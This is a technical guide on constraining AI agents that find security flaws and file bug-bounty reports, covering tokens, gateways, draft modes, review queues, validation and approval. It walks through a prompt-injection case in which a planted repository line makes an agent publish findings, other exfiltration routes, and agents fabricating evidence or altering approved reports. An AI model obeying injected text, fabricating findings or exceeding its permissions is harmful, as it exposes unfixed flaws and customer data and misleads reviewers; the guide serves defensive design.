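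This setup does not work for the small firm that found the exposed invoices, because the firm is reporting to someone else's program. It must use HackerOne's separate interface for researchers, which rejects organization tokens, according to HackerOne's *Getting Started Hacker API*.

The researcher interface uses a personal token, and HackerOne describes no way to restrict that token to one program or to read-only access. Generating a new token revokes the old one, so the firm can't give its agent a limited token and keep a stronger one for sending. It should keep its only token in a separate process, which can look up a program's scope for the agent and send a report once a person has approved it.

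### Following an injected instruction

Suppose the firm's agent scans a public code repository and finds a real flaw in the login system. An attacker has added a line to one of the files, telling AI tools to post all security findings as public issues. It looks like an ordinary project rule, and the agent follows it. What happens next depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What can stop publication |
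|---|---|---|
| Direct tools | Calls a tool that creates a public issue | Only a prompt from the application, if it asks the user first |
| Gateway | Makes the same call through the gateway | A rule against creating public issues |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Writes a request to create an issue | The detection job, or a rule about which outputs and repositories are allowed |
| Dreadnode | Puts the finding in the review queue | The lack of any connection to a public issue tracker, and the reviewer |

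An agent whose only outside tool is the unofficial HackerOne server can't create a GitHub issue. But many agents that examine code also have a tool for the site that hosts the code, and the injected line would work through that tool. A gateway placed only in front of HackerOne would not intercept the call.

If the workflow runs in the firm's own repository, GitHub's system blocks requests to other repositories unless the operator has allowed them. This protection does not apply if the project's maintainers run the scan inside the public repository, because the system allows requests to the workflow's own repository.

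The default settings make this case worse. If the operator does not configure any safe outputs, GitHub lets the agent create one issue per run, which is enough to publish a working exploit. The detection model may not flag the issue, since the operator asked the agent to describe vulnerabilities. Anyone who runs a security scan in a public repository should therefore turn off issue creation explicitly or send the results to a private repository.

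Dreadnode's settings stop the instruction earlier, as long as the agent has no other way to reach the internet. The worst result within the system is a strange finding in the queue, which the reviewer can dismiss.

### Other ways out

Agents that look for vulnerabilities often have general tools, and several of these can do the work of a submit button.

An agent can fill in the submission form without an API token if its browser is logged in to HackerOne. Syed notes that browser-control tools may have access to the user's local profile, and that public reports describe exposure of logged-in sessions. The agent should have a fresh browser profile with only the accounts it needs for testing.

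An email tool can submit reports just as directly when a maintainer accepts them by email. If the agent needs email for its work, the operator can limit the tool to internal addresses.

A general network tool is harder to control because the agent could use it to post its findings on a site that requires no account. An attacker could also plant a working token for another account in the scanned repository and tell the agent to use it. Hiding the operator's own credentials would prevent neither. GitHub's list of permitted domains helps because it blocks traffic to any site the operator has not approved.

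A list of allowed domains can still be too broad. The operator might allow HackerOne's API to let the agent check a program's scope, but the same address also accepts reports. The separate sending process could look up the scope instead. An agent that tests a live website needs access to that site, which may have a contact form or public forum where the agent could send a report. Testing a private copy of the site, if one is available, avoids the problem. Otherwise the operator needs rules for individual pages and types of request.

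Logs can also expose findings. GitHub warns that an error message may include private data in a workflow log, and outsiders can read those logs in a public repository.

All these restrictions work only if the agent cannot change the settings they depend on. GitHub records a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a workflow's configuration and checks it before running the workflow to detect tampering. This check does not help if an attacker takes over the source repository and changes the workflow there, so GitHub recommends code review and protected branches, which require a person to approve changes to the controls.

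## Draft-only modes

An operator who removes an agent's submit tool usually still wants the agent to write the report, which a draft-only mode allows. Software makers use "draft" for several different things, and some of these drafts are much closer to reaching the recipient than others.

| Kind of draft | Example | Where the text is | Who can read it | What turns it into a submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
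| Local file | h1mcp | The user's computer | Any person or program with access to the user's files | A tool call, which the agent can make |
| Entry in an internal queue | Dreadnode | The sender's project in Dreadnode | The sender's reviewers | A person who chooses to submit it |
| Draft on the recipient's platform | HackerOne report intents | HackerOne's servers | The researcher and HackerOne, but normally not the program | A request with the researcher's token |
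| Simulated run | GitHub Agentic Workflows | The summary of the workflow run | Anyone who can view the run | Nothing: the operator has to turn the mode off and run the workflow again |

Of these four, only Dreadnode's queue both keeps the agent from sending and gives a person a finished report to send.

### Local files

h1mcp saves each draft as a JSON file in a folder under the user's home directory, according to uunw. Saving a draft sends nothing to HackerOne. But the files describe unfixed flaws, and other programs running under the user's account, such as a backup tool, may be able to read them. The agent can also edit a draft after a person has read it, because h1mcp has no tool for locking one. Once the agent submits a draft successfully, h1mcp deletes the file, so the operator has no local copy of what went out.

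The recommended setup runs h1mcp in a Docker container, an isolated environment that the suggested command deletes when the server stops. The command doesn't connect the container to a folder on the user's computer, so any drafts will probably be deleted too. An operator who wants to review drafts later has to connect a folder.

The setup instructions also describe a mistake that comes close to a true draft-only mode. If the user forgets to pass the HackerOne credentials into the container, the server will still start, but HackerOne will reject every request. The agent should still be able to save local drafts, but any attempt to submit one would fail. A person could then read the draft and paste it into HackerOne's form. However, the agent could no longer look up a program's scope through the server.

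### An internal queue

In Dreadnode, an agent with permission to stage can add a finding to the "Staged Findings" queue. Dreadnode's *Review and submit results* explains that staging makes no outbound request and does not decrypt the destination's credentials. The finding also keeps its old status, so nobody should mistake it for one that has been submitted.

If the agent stages the same finding twice for the same destination, Dreadnode returns the existing entry. An agent stuck in a loop therefore can't fill the queue with copies of one finding, though it could still add several findings describing the same flaw in different words.

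Dreadnode builds the payload when a reviewer opens the preview, so the reviewer sees any changes made to the finding since the agent staged it. The preview warns about template fields Dreadnode could not fill and about unverified findings. The reviewer can edit some fields before submitting. For a batch, a final screen shows exactly what Dreadnode will send and record.

Each entry is staged, submitted or dismissed. If HackerOne rejects a report from a batch or cannot be reached, the entry stays staged and the reviewer can try again.

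### Drafts on HackerOne

HackerOne added "report intents" to its API for researchers on September 29, 2025. HackerOne's *Getting Started* describes them as draft reports that a researcher can develop with AI assistance before submitting them. The documentation for j0hndo's *hackerone-mcp*, a different server from AxiomSec's despite the shared name, lists the requests involved:

1. Create. A `POST` request to `/hackers/report_intents` starts a draft.
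2. Update. A `PATCH` request with the draft's ID changes it.
3. Attach. Separate requests upload, list and delete files such as screenshots.
4. Submit. A `POST` request to the draft's own `/submit` address turns it into a report.
5. Delete. A `DELETE` request removes the draft.

HackerOne requires the researcher's token with every request and describes no separate permission for drafting. j0hndo's server uses the same username and token to create drafts and to submit them. A platform draft therefore does not enforce human approval by itself, because an agent that can create a draft can also submit it immediately, or skip the draft and file a report directly.

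A report intent is also less private than a local file. Creating one sends the text to HackerOne. According to uunw, an AI assistant there checks the description before the researcher writes a full report. Attachments also go to HackerOne when the agent uploads them. If the small firm's agent attaches the exposed invoices to a draft, HackerOne holds another company's customer data even if the firm never files the report.

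The program should not see the draft yet. In *Report Assistant*, which covers drafting on the website, HackerOne promises not to share the report with the program before submission. The same presumably applies to drafts created through the API. HackerOne's interface for programs includes an activity type called `activity-draft-started`, but the changelog doesn't explain what it reveals or to whom.

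A submitted report records both when the researcher created it and when they submitted it. HackerOne notes that the two times are identical if there was no draft. A sender can use the gap between them to measure how long its drafts wait for review.

The submit step can also be hard to check for software that inspects tool calls. In the server listed on Glama, the agent supplies the program, title and description when it creates the draft, but only the draft's ID when it submits. A gateway that checks the program's name would not find it in the submit call. It could check the name when the agent creates the draft, but it would also have to record which draft belonged to which program.

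Report intents can be safe if a separate process holds the token. That process can let the agent create and edit drafts and upload files, but refuse its requests to submit a draft or file a report directly. Once a draft is ready, the process should block further changes so that the agent can't alter it between the reviewer's decision and the submission. It should then fetch the text from HackerOne and show it to the reviewer.

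### A simulated run

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a "staged mode", which GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes as a way to run a workflow and see what it would create. The agent does its full analysis, but GitHub skips the writes and shows a preview on the run's summary page instead of putting reports in a queue. For an issue, the preview includes the title, full text, labels and assignees.

GitHub recommends running the workflow in staged mode on a real event, reading the preview and adjusting the instructions until the output looks right. The operator then turns staged mode off. This works well for testing a workflow but poorly for approving a particular report, because the operator can't send the previewed text directly. They have to run the workflow again, and the language model may write something different the second time.

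An operator can turn staged mode on or off for each type of output, overriding the general setting. A workflow could therefore preview its issues but accidentally post real comments, and a public comment can expose a flaw as easily as a public issue.

Custom outputs are riskier than GitHub's built-in ones, which all respect staged mode. A custom job only receives a variable that indicates whether the mode is on, and the job's own code has to check it and skip the real action. Sending reports to HackerOne would require a custom job, and if its programmer forgot the check, a run in staged mode would file a real report.

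A preview of a security report may also expose the vulnerability, because it would contain the same exploit steps as the report. In a public repository, an operator should assume that outsiders can read both the summary and the logs. Tests that use real findings should therefore run in a private repository.

### GitHub's draft advisories

GitHub uses "draft" differently again, to mean a security advisory that hasn't been published. A security advisory is a notice that tells users about a vulnerability, and maintainers can prepare one privately. GitHub describes private vulnerability reporting as "proposing a draft repository advisory" to the maintainers, so they already have the report while the advisory is still a draft.

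The order of events is:

1. The maintainers turn on private vulnerability reporting for their repository.
2. A reporter fills in the form and clicks "Submit report". GitHub tells the reporter that it has notified the maintainers, and adds the reporter as a collaborator on the proposed advisory, according to GitHub's instructions for reporters.
3. The report appears in the maintainers' list of advisories as "Needs triage".
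4. The maintainers accept it, ask questions or reject it.
5. If they accept it, it becomes a draft security advisory, as GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) explains. The maintainers and the reporter can then work on the wording and the fix in private.

The notification goes out at the second step, before anyone has accepted the report. GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* says it goes to repository administrators and security managers, depending on their notification settings. A maintainer who receives no alert can still find the report in the list. When curl used this feature, GitHub emailed the full text of each report to the team, so deleting the advisory later would not have recalled the email.

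Researchers can also file these reports through GitHub's API. An operator should treat any tool that does this as a submit tool, even if its name contains "draft" or "propose".

The exception is a draft advisory in the operator's own repository. If the small firm's agent finds a flaw in the firm's own software, a draft advisory there is an internal document, readable only by the people who need to fix the flaw. The same type of draft in another project's repository would be a submission, so a rule for this tool has to depend on who owns the repository.

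### Who may move a report forward

A system for sending reports needs clear rules for who can change a report's status. The following arrangement uses six states: drafted, staged, approved, sent, rejected and expired.

| From | To | Who may cause the change |
|---|---|---|
| No report | Drafted | The agent or a person |
| Drafted | Staged | The agent or a person, if the report passes the automatic checks |
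| Staged | Drafted | The reviewer, who returns it for more work |
| Staged | Approved | Only the reviewer |
| Staged | Rejected | Only the reviewer |
| Staged or approved | Expired | A timer, after a period that the operator sets |
| Approved | Staged | The reviewer, who withdraws approval, or the system, if anything in the payload changes |
| Approved | Sent | Only the separate process that holds the credential |
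| Rejected or expired | Drafted | A person, who reopens it as a new version |

The agent can edit a report only while it is in the drafted state, so the text cannot change during review. The agent should not be able to remove a report from the queue either, because a prompt injection could then make the agent hide a real flaw before anyone saw it.

Once a report is marked "sent", that status never changes, even if the sender later closes the report on HackerOne. Moving it back to "drafted" would mislead the system's operator.

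Few products need all six states. Dreadnode combines approval and sending in one action, which works well when the reviewer is present and the report can go out immediately. A separate approved state is useful if reports have to wait, for instance when the sender has reached its daily limit. Approval should also expire, since a report may become inaccurate while it waits.

HackerOne's report intents have a much shorter path from draft to submitted report, and the sender can make every change with the same token. To add the missing review states, the sender has to keep its own record of which drafts a reviewer has seen and approved.

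### Misleading names

A tool's name doesn't reliably indicate whether it submits a report or only creates a draft. In HackerOne's API, "Create Report" files a report with the program immediately, while "Create Submission" on the bug bounty platform Intigriti opens a new draft.

`submit_report_intent` sends the report to HackerOne, but its name is especially easy to misread as only notifying HackerOne that the researcher intends to send one. Someone writing access rules in a hurry could group it with `create_report_intent` and `update_report_intent` and allow all three.

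A server's general description can also mislead. j0hndo calls the *hackerone-mcp* server "read-safe by design", although it includes two tools that submit reports and others that change and delete drafts. The phrase appears to mean only that the server leaves out HackerOne's functions for program owners. An operator should check which request each tool makes and try the tool on a sandbox program before giving it to an agent.

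### When a platform exposes its drafts

Drafts meant to be private can still leak. A bug in HackerOne's "Export Reports" feature once let program managers see draft reports, according to *Program managers can see draft reports using Export Reports feature*, an entry in the Vulners vulnerability database. A user discovered the bug after finding draft titles in an exported file. The bug disclosed personal information without the reporter's permission.

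HackerOne had other bugs of this kind. In *Draft report exposure via slack alerting system for programs*, imranhudaa (2023) reported that drafts could leak through the Slack alerts that programs receive. According to Vulners's summary of *Private draft report exposure in a program* (jay, 2024), when a program added people as viewers, HackerOne subscribed them to the program's draft reports and notified them of every comment on a draft.

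In each case the draft leaked to the program. That is less harmful than a public leak, because the program would normally have received the report. But the sender might have been about to remove a password, correct a false claim or drop the report. An agent's unchecked drafts are likely to contain more of these problems than the reports a person finally approves.

Vulners' *Unauthenticated user can upload an attachment to the last updated report draft* describes a flaw in a form that let people report without an account. A stranger could add a file to a draft, so a reviewer who had read only the text could have sent a file that nobody on the team had chosen. Vulners' *Security@ email forwarding and Embedded Submission drafts* describes how someone could use drafts to obtain copies of attachments that other users had deleted, so deleting a draft does not reliably remove a secret from it.

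These are past bugs, and the public summaries do not show how many drafts leaked. The bugs are still a good reason to keep early drafts on the sender's own systems, and to remove passwords and customer data before creating a draft on the recipient's platform. An internal queue can also leak, and it may hold exploits for many unfixed flaws in different companies' products, so it needs at least as much protection as the agent's other findings.

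### Stale drafts and queues nobody reads

A draft can become outdated before it is submitted if the vendor fixes the flaw, another researcher reports it, or the program changes its scope. For example, a report that an agent drafted for Google's open-source program in late September could have been impossible to submit after the October freeze.

Technical requirements also change. In September 2026, HackerOne made severity a required field by default, first for eligible new programs and a week later for eligible existing ones. The API now returns an error if a report omits severity and the program requires it. A draft without severity that was complete in early September could therefore fail at the end of the month.

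That failure is at least visible. A stale report that the server accepts is worse, because the recipient spends time on a flaw that no longer exists. Before sending an old draft, the sender should check that the program is still open, the product is still in scope and the flaw still works on the current version. The expiry timer in the table above forces this check. Its length should depend on how quickly the product changes. A few days may be right for a website that changes daily, while a flaw in a rarely updated device may remain valid for months.

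Expiry can also hide neglect. If nobody reads the queue, reports of real vulnerabilities expire along with the false reports, and the vendor never learns about those vulnerabilities. The agent's operator may believe the system is working because the agent keeps finding flaws and staging reports without errors.

Small details in the interface make this more likely. Dreadnode's queue shows only "finding" items by default, so a reviewer has to choose "All types" to see anything an agent staged under another type. A reviewer can also dismiss an entry without confirming, and the app has no way to restore it. The dismissed entry remains visible through a filter, but a reviewer would have to know to look there.

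A queue can also fall behind because the agent works faster than its reviewers. An Elastic engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. At that rate, one person doing nothing else could review 8 to 16 reports in an eight-hour day. If an agent staged 20 reports a day, the backlog would grow by 4 to 12 reports a day. Elastic's figure is for the recipient's work, but a reviewer on the sending side has to answer many of the same questions.

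Each queue should therefore have a named person responsible for it, and an alert that reaches someone else if that person is away. Alerts should go out before reports expire, starting with the most severe findings. If the backlog keeps growing, the operator can pause the agent's search for new flaws until the reviewers catch up.

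## Checking required fields and evidence

Automatic checks can keep a review queue manageable by returning bad drafts to the agent before a person spends time on them. They work at three levels:

| Level | Example for the invoice report | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Is there a title, and is the asset ID a number? | Ordinary code |
| Consistency | Does the asset belong to the program, and does the severity match its score? | Ordinary code |
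| Consistency | Does the description support the claimed impact? | A language model or a person |
| Truth | Can one customer really open another's invoice? | A test environment in which software runs the steps |

The checks that take the least effort should run first, because there is no point in building a test environment for a report with no steps to test. But an agent can invent a complete and consistent report, so passing these checks is only weak evidence that the flaw exists.

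### Required fields

HackerOne's four required fields include a description, which should contain the steps to reproduce the flaw, according to its documentation. The steps have no separate field, so checking that the description isn't empty doesn't show whether it includes them. The sample report in the same documentation would pass a check for non-empty fields with the description "Soo much vuln" and the impact "Soo much impact".

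Severity is one of five words: none, low, medium, high or critical. The weakness type and the affected asset are whole numbers that refer to entries in HackerOne's lists.

A program can also add custom fields. HackerOne's *Customer Resources* shows that each field has a flag for whether it is required and can have a pattern that the answer must match. An organization that files reports in its own program can look up these definitions and check its answers against them before sending anything. But HackerOne's API sets custom values through a separate request on an existing report, and Dreadnode warns that the request that creates a report cannot supply them. If a program requires a custom field, a person has to file the report on the website.

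Since March 10, 2026, HackerOne's API for organizations has returned a clear error when a required custom field is missing. Before that, it returned a generic server error, according to HackerOne. The change matters for agents because a server error looks temporary, so software often retries the request.

HackerOne has required a severity by default since September, and the error for a missing one also names the field. HackerOne's *September 2026 Changelog* (2026) explains that triage now routes reports by their initial severity, and that critical reports without one had been sitting in the backlog. Programs can turn the requirement off. HackerOne also did not automatically turn it on for existing programs that were entry-level disclosure programs or accepted only Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores, so a sender has to check each program's settings.

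GitHub asks for less in a private vulnerability report. AprovanLabs's published copy of GitHub's schema requires only the repository's owner and name, a summary, and a description.

A CVE record is a public catalogue entry that gives a vulnerability a standard number. An authorized organization publishes it, often after a fix. Readers use it to find out whether they are affected, so the record must name a product.

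| | HackerOne report | GitHub private report | CVE record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Program | Repository owner and name | CVE number and assigning organization |
| Text | Title, description and impact | Summary and description | Description |
| Affected product | Optional | Optional | Required, with version information |
| Severity | Required if the program's settings say so | Optional | Optional |
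| Public reference | Not required | Not required | At least one |
| Working demonstration | Not required | Not required | Not required |

HackerOne's conduct rules require a working demonstration, but the server can accept a report without one, which the program will then close as not applicable. The sender's checks therefore have to be stricter than the API's.

### A default that hides a missing judgment

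Suppose the company that makes the invoice application runs its own agent and uses Dreadnode to file findings in its HackerOne program. The agent finds the exposed invoices but never assesses how serious the flaw is. Dreadnode documents what happens to the empty field:

1. Dreadnode's template looks for a severity and finds none. The preview shows an empty field with a warning.
2. The reviewer can fill it in, but Dreadnode treats severity as optional, so the reviewer can also submit the report as it is.
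3. Dreadnode changes the empty value to "info".
4. HackerOne receives "info" as "none".

In programs that accept manual ratings, "none" is a valid severity, and HackerOne treats it differently from a blank. Dreadnode's report therefore passes the form check with "none", although nobody judged its severity. If Dreadnode had left the field blank in a program that requires severity, the API would have rejected the report and someone would have had to choose a rating. Instead, triagers see a flaw rated as having no severity. Because HackerOne routes reports by initial severity, a serious flaw could wait behind trivial ones.

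Copied code can also put default values into reports. HackerOne's sample request for creating a report sets the severity to "none" and the weakness and asset IDs to 0. A programmer who copies it and changes only the text fields will give every report a severity of "none".

Dreadnode instead leaves out bad ID numbers. If an agent writes the asset's name where its number should be, the report goes out with no asset. HackerOne doesn't require one, so the mistake produces no error.

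Even with a clear error message, an agent that learns that severity is missing and can choose from five words will probably pick one and try again. Software that forces a model's answer to fit a schema has the same effect, because the model can only return a permitted value even if it has no basis for choosing one. The recipient then can't tell whether the severity was assessed or guessed.

Every required field in the sender's own system needs either an "unknown" option or a way for the agent to refuse to complete the report. HackerOne's list of severities has no "unknown", so that value has to stay in the sender's system. The agent can stage a report with an unknown severity, but the process that sends reports should reject it until a reviewer has chosen a severity from HackerOne's list. The CVE format already allows "unknown" in one field, the status of a product version.

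GitHub Agentic Workflows similarly lets an agent return `missing_data` or `report_incomplete` when it cannot finish a task, and `noop` when there is nothing to do. GitHub requires every implementation to support these outputs and to reject invalid input instead of continuing in a weaker form.

An agent may overuse "unknown" to avoid work. The operator can require a reason each time and limit the option to fields that a reviewer can reasonably fill in, such as severity. This excludes reproduction steps, because a report without them isn't ready for review.

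### Checking that the parts agree

Code can compare a draft with the program's published scope. HackerOne's record for each asset shows whether the program accepts reports about it and the maximum severity allowed. A draft fails if its asset ID is not in the scope or the asset is closed to reports. A severity above the maximum should only produce a warning, because programs have been able to override that limit since October 30. If the API returns no usable scope, as happened with 23 of the paying programs in pwnkit's audit, the result should be "unknown", and a person should read the policy.

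Since April, researchers have also been able to fetch a list of the report categories that a program excludes from rewards, according to HackerOne. Deciding whether a finding belongs in one of these categories may take a language model because, for example, a report that describes flooding a server with requests might never use the words "denial of service".

Code can also confirm that every file mentioned in the text is attached. It can search the text and the files for passwords and session tokens, though it will miss formats it doesn't recognize.

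Severity scores are another good target for code. CVSS calculates a score from 0 to 10 from a set of choices called a vector. For the exposed invoices, a reasonable vector under CVSS 3.1 would say that the attacker works over the network, needs no special conditions, needs an ordinary account and needs no help from a victim. The attack exposes confidential data but changes and disrupts nothing. Each choice has a fixed number:

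- Exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84
- Impact: 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60
- Score: the sum is 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5

Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium. If the agent gave this vector but called the flaw critical, code would find the mismatch immediately.

Code cannot check whether the vector describes the flaw correctly. If the attacker needed no account, the privileges-required value would change from 0.62 to 0.85, the score would rise to 7.5 and the flaw would be rated high. The score matches the vector in both versions, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the application.

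Experts disagree about such choices too. HackerOne also assigns CVE numbers, and the US standards agency NIST compares the company's CVSS choices with its own. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HackerOne as of 07/10/2026* (2026) gave HackerOne an alignment score of 79.5, in the middle of three bands. For one vulnerability, CVE-2025-23168, HackerOne rated the effects on confidentiality and integrity as low, but NIST rated both as high because the description listed nothing that would limit them.

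### HackerOne's Report Assistant

HackerOne offers an AI tool, Report Assistant, that checks a draft before submission. It covers seven points, according to HackerOne:

1. Are the steps to reproduce clear, specific and complete?
2. Does the report explain the expected and actual behavior?
3. Does it explain the potential harm?
4. Does the asset match the program's scope?
5. Does the severity estimate fit the vulnerability?
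6. Does the report include screenshots, logs or a proof of concept where they would be useful?
7. Has the writer completed the required custom fields?

The last point is a form check that ordinary code could do. The others mostly concern clarity and consistency. None of them involves running the proof of concept, so a fabricated screenshot could satisfy the sixth.

The tool leaves the important decisions to the researcher. It changes nothing unless the researcher asks, and it submits the asset, weakness and severity the researcher selected, even if it suggested others. Researchers can use the standard form instead.

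That is sensible for a person who knows what they found and needs help explaining it. It protects much less when an agent wrote the draft, because the agent can ask the tool to improve the impact section and, if the finding is false, end up with a more convincing false report. An operator can still use these checks to catch unclear drafts, but should not count a clean result as evidence that the flaw exists.

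### Running the demonstration

The best automatic test of a report is to follow its steps on a clean copy of the product. For the invoice flaw, this could work as follows:

1. The checking software installs a fresh copy of the application at the version named in the report. The agent should not prepare this copy, because it could change a setting or some code and create the flaw it claims to have found.
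2. The software runs the copy on a disposable machine with no real credentials or customer data.
3. It creates two customer accounts and puts a random invoice number in the second. The agent never sees this number.
4. It follows the report's steps exactly as written, using only the first account.
5. It searches the response for the random number. If the number appears, the first customer has read the second customer's invoice.
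6. It repeats the test with an ordinary request that should not reveal the number. If the number appears again, the test is faulty.

The fifth step is a simple comparison, so a confident explanation from the agent cannot affect the result. XBOW, which makes an AI tool for security testing, also avoids relying on a model's verdict. Its tool reported 285 vulnerabilities and became the first non-human to top HackerOne's US leaderboard, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, credited deterministic validation (checks that give the same answer every time) and warned people "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability".

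NYU doesn't report how many findings those checks removed. The nearest published numbers indicate how many false findings there may be to remove. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% when it used several leading models on its own products. The rate fell after the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. If the 30% is the share of findings that were false, a perfect check before that training would have removed about 30 of every 100 findings.

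Reproduction would not remove all false positives, because some describe real behavior that isn't a security flaw. In the Mythos scan of curl, one of the four rejected findings was an ordinary bug, which a test could have reproduced.

Some products are also hard to copy. The small firm that found the exposed invoices can't install another company's hosted service. If the program's rules allow it, the firm can open two accounts of its own on the live site and try to read one account's data from the other, without touching a real customer's data. Other flaws need special hardware or depend on rare timing. The test therefore needs three possible results: reproduced, not reproduced and could not test. A person should decide what to do with reports in the last group, since some may well describe real flaws.

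### Validation by reading code

A language model can check a finding by reading the product's source code and following the data through it, without running anything. HackerOne has published more measurements of this method than of reproduction.

*We Benchmarked Opus 4.7 on Vulnerability Validation. Here's What We Found* (Mazlumoglu, Van Der Velde and Wijpkema) describes how HackerOne's engineers compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities. For each CVE, they gave the model the code from before and after the fix and asked whether it was vulnerable. Opus 4.7 produced about 3.5 times fewer false positives than Opus 4.6. When Opus 4.6 called a critical vulnerability valid, it was right only 6 times out of 10, while Opus 4.7 was almost always right.

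The older model's one advantage was that it missed very few real vulnerabilities. The number of findings a check removes is therefore a poor measure of its quality, since a check that rejected everything would remove every true report along with the false ones. For its own benchmark, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports both how often a model flags safe code and how often it misses a real flaw. A sender also needs both figures. The second is easier to overlook because recipients won't complain about reports they never receive.

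*GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Sonnet 4.6*, a later HackerOne test by Prins, Wijpkema and Mazlumoglu, compared three models, all since replaced by newer ones, on 38 cases of vulnerable and patched code. The best and worst models differed by only one verdict. All three were more than 80% accurate with a generic agent, and HackerOne raised accuracy to 98% with better prompts and tools. The 98% may be optimistic, because HackerOne gives no result for cases held out while it improved the agent, and it sells a validation service.

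Two or more models shared 75% of the errors, so a majority vote barely helped. In one case, the vulnerable code checked its input too weakly, and all three models took the check as proof that the code was safe. If an operator asks a second model to confirm the first one's finding, the second may repeat the same mistake.

Consistency was a problem too. In a separate test on reports about a web application, GPT-5.5 called a real vulnerability "Fabricated", then "Valid" when the engineers ran the same input again. If a sender relies on a single run to decide whether to submit a report, it could reject a real one by chance.

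Reading code is still useful when reproduction is impossible, or as a quick first look. But it requires the source code, which an outside researcher often doesn't have.

### The FAST proposal on severity

Anderson (2026) argues in *FAST* (Framework for Autonomous Severity and Triage) that AI agents consistently overstate severity, and blames CVSS for describing abstract risk instead of what triagers accept. *FAST* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. Cale Anderson, its only author, submitted it independently. The proposal has no IETF endorsement and expires on February 7, 2027.

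Axios offers some support for the main claim, reporting that XBOW found Mythos sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings. The draft has no figures comparing agents with people. Its rules come from one security researcher's reports over several years and from what programs decided about them. Anderson acknowledges that this history reflects one person's choice of targets and style of testing.

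The draft tells an agent to submit a report only if it can answer yes to six questions:

1. Can it show a request and a response that prove the issue?
2. Does the flaw let an attacker reach data or functions that should be off limits?
3. Could a triager confirm it in less than two minutes?
4. Is the impact clear without extra explanation?
5. Does the report say how many users or records the flaw affects, or that the number has no limit?
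6. Is this a confirmed vulnerability, and no longer just a lead?

These are good questions for a reviewer, but they make a weak automatic gate because the agent answers them about its own work. The two-minute limit would also exclude serious flaws that take longer to set up.

Anderson found that about a third of rejected reports had no reproducible request and response, and calls this the strongest single sign of rejection. A check for this evidence alone would still have let through about two-thirds of the rejected reports.

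Roughly 99% of the paid reports with high or critical severity had an impact section. The draft doesn't give the share for rejected reports, so the section may be just as common in those.

Some of the rules could do harm if an agent followed them mechanically. The draft bans words such as "potential" and "possibly", which appeared in only about 5% of those paid reports. An agent can comply by deleting the word without proving the claim, which deprives the reader of a useful warning. The draft also asks for authentication tokens in the sample requests. A sender should replace these with placeholders, or use tokens from test accounts and revoke them before sending the report.

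The draft requires an agent that can't decide between two severity levels to choose the lower one, because programs in Anderson's data lowered ratings or rejected reports much more often than they raised ratings. This is a reasonable way to counter exaggeration, but on HackerOne a report rated too low may wait longer.

CVSS is also probably not the main cause of inflated ratings. The exposed invoices score 6.5 (medium) under the vector above. Under the draft's decision tree, access to a limited set of other people's sensitive records is high, and a separate table in the draft makes it critical. Even an agent that chose the lower of these two ratings would rate the flaw above its CVSS score. A better safeguard is to make the agent state what it demonstrated and have the reviewer compare the rating with that.

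### A false report that passes every form check

One of the reports in HackerOne's web application test claimed an SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, and supported the claim with fabricated screenshots. An agent could produce a similar report about the invoice application:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Program | The invoice company's program |
| Title | SQL injection in invoice search lets any customer read and change all invoices |
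| Description | Four numbered steps, the web request, and a response that lists other customers' invoices |
| Impact | Any customer with an account can read and change every invoice |
| Severity | High, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.1 |
| Weakness | HackerOne's number for SQL injection |
| Asset | The number of the invoice application, which is in scope |

Every required field in the form has a value, and both IDs are whole numbers. The report also passes the consistency checks, because the asset belongs to the program and the vector for an attacker with an ordinary account who can read and change all the data does produce a score of 8.1, which is high. The steps are clear, the impact is specific and there is supporting evidence, so Report Assistant might not flag any problems.

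But the flaw does not exist, and the agent made up the response. The application uses parameterized queries, so the database treats whatever a customer types as text to search for and never as a command.

A model with access to the source code could discover this. In HackerOne's test, Opus 4.7 compared the supposed responses with the data the application's code returns. According to Prins and colleagues, the fields did not match, and the model concluded that someone had fabricated the evidence. Sonnet 4.6 noticed the parameterized query but went no further.

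The small firm has no source code, so it has to run the steps. With the program's permission, its checking software opens two test accounts and creates an invoice with a random number in the second. It logs in to the second account to confirm the invoice is there, then sends the report's request from the first. The application returns an empty list, and the invoice in the second account has not changed. The software marks the report "not reproduced" and returns it to the agent with the real response attached.

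## The human approval step

Code can't decide whether a draft that has passed the automatic checks should go to this recipient now. An approval gate has to make sure that a qualified person decides this, and that the recipient then gets exactly what that person approved. Good software can largely guarantee that the sent text matches the approved text. It is harder to make sure that people read carefully, especially after dozens of similar requests.

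### From request to release

Suppose the small firm's agent has staged its report about the exposed invoices, and a test with two of the firm's own accounts has reproduced the flaw. A sound approval then goes through five steps:

1. The staging system saves a copy of the whole payload, including the recipient and every attachment. The agent can't change this copy.
2. The review screen shows the copy in full, with any warnings from the automatic checks.
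3. The reviewer corrects the fields that the system lets people edit. Each edit creates a new version, and the automatic checks run again.
4. The reviewer approves one version. The system records the reviewer's name, the time, the version and the moment when the approval expires.
5. The separate process that holds the HackerOne token confirms that the approved version has not changed, and sends it.

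The reviewer should be free to fix the wording, correct the severity or delete a customer's name. But changing the recipient should return the report to the drafted state, because the scope check no longer applies and the exploit could reach the wrong company.

### Why approval attaches to the exact payload

If a system records only that somebody approved report 42, the agent can still change the report after approval. Suppose the reviewer approved a version whose evidence came from the firm's test accounts. Before the report is sent, the agent replaces that evidence with a real customer's invoice because it judges the invoice more convincing. Report 42 is still marked as approved, so the customer's invoice goes to HackerOne without anyone having attacked the system.

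A hash can keep a report that changed after approval from being sent. When the reviewer approves the report, the system stores a hash of the payload. The sending process computes the hash again just before sending. If even one character has changed, the hashes differ and the report returns to the review queue. The hash must cover everything the recipient will get, because a hash of the description alone would miss a swapped attachment.

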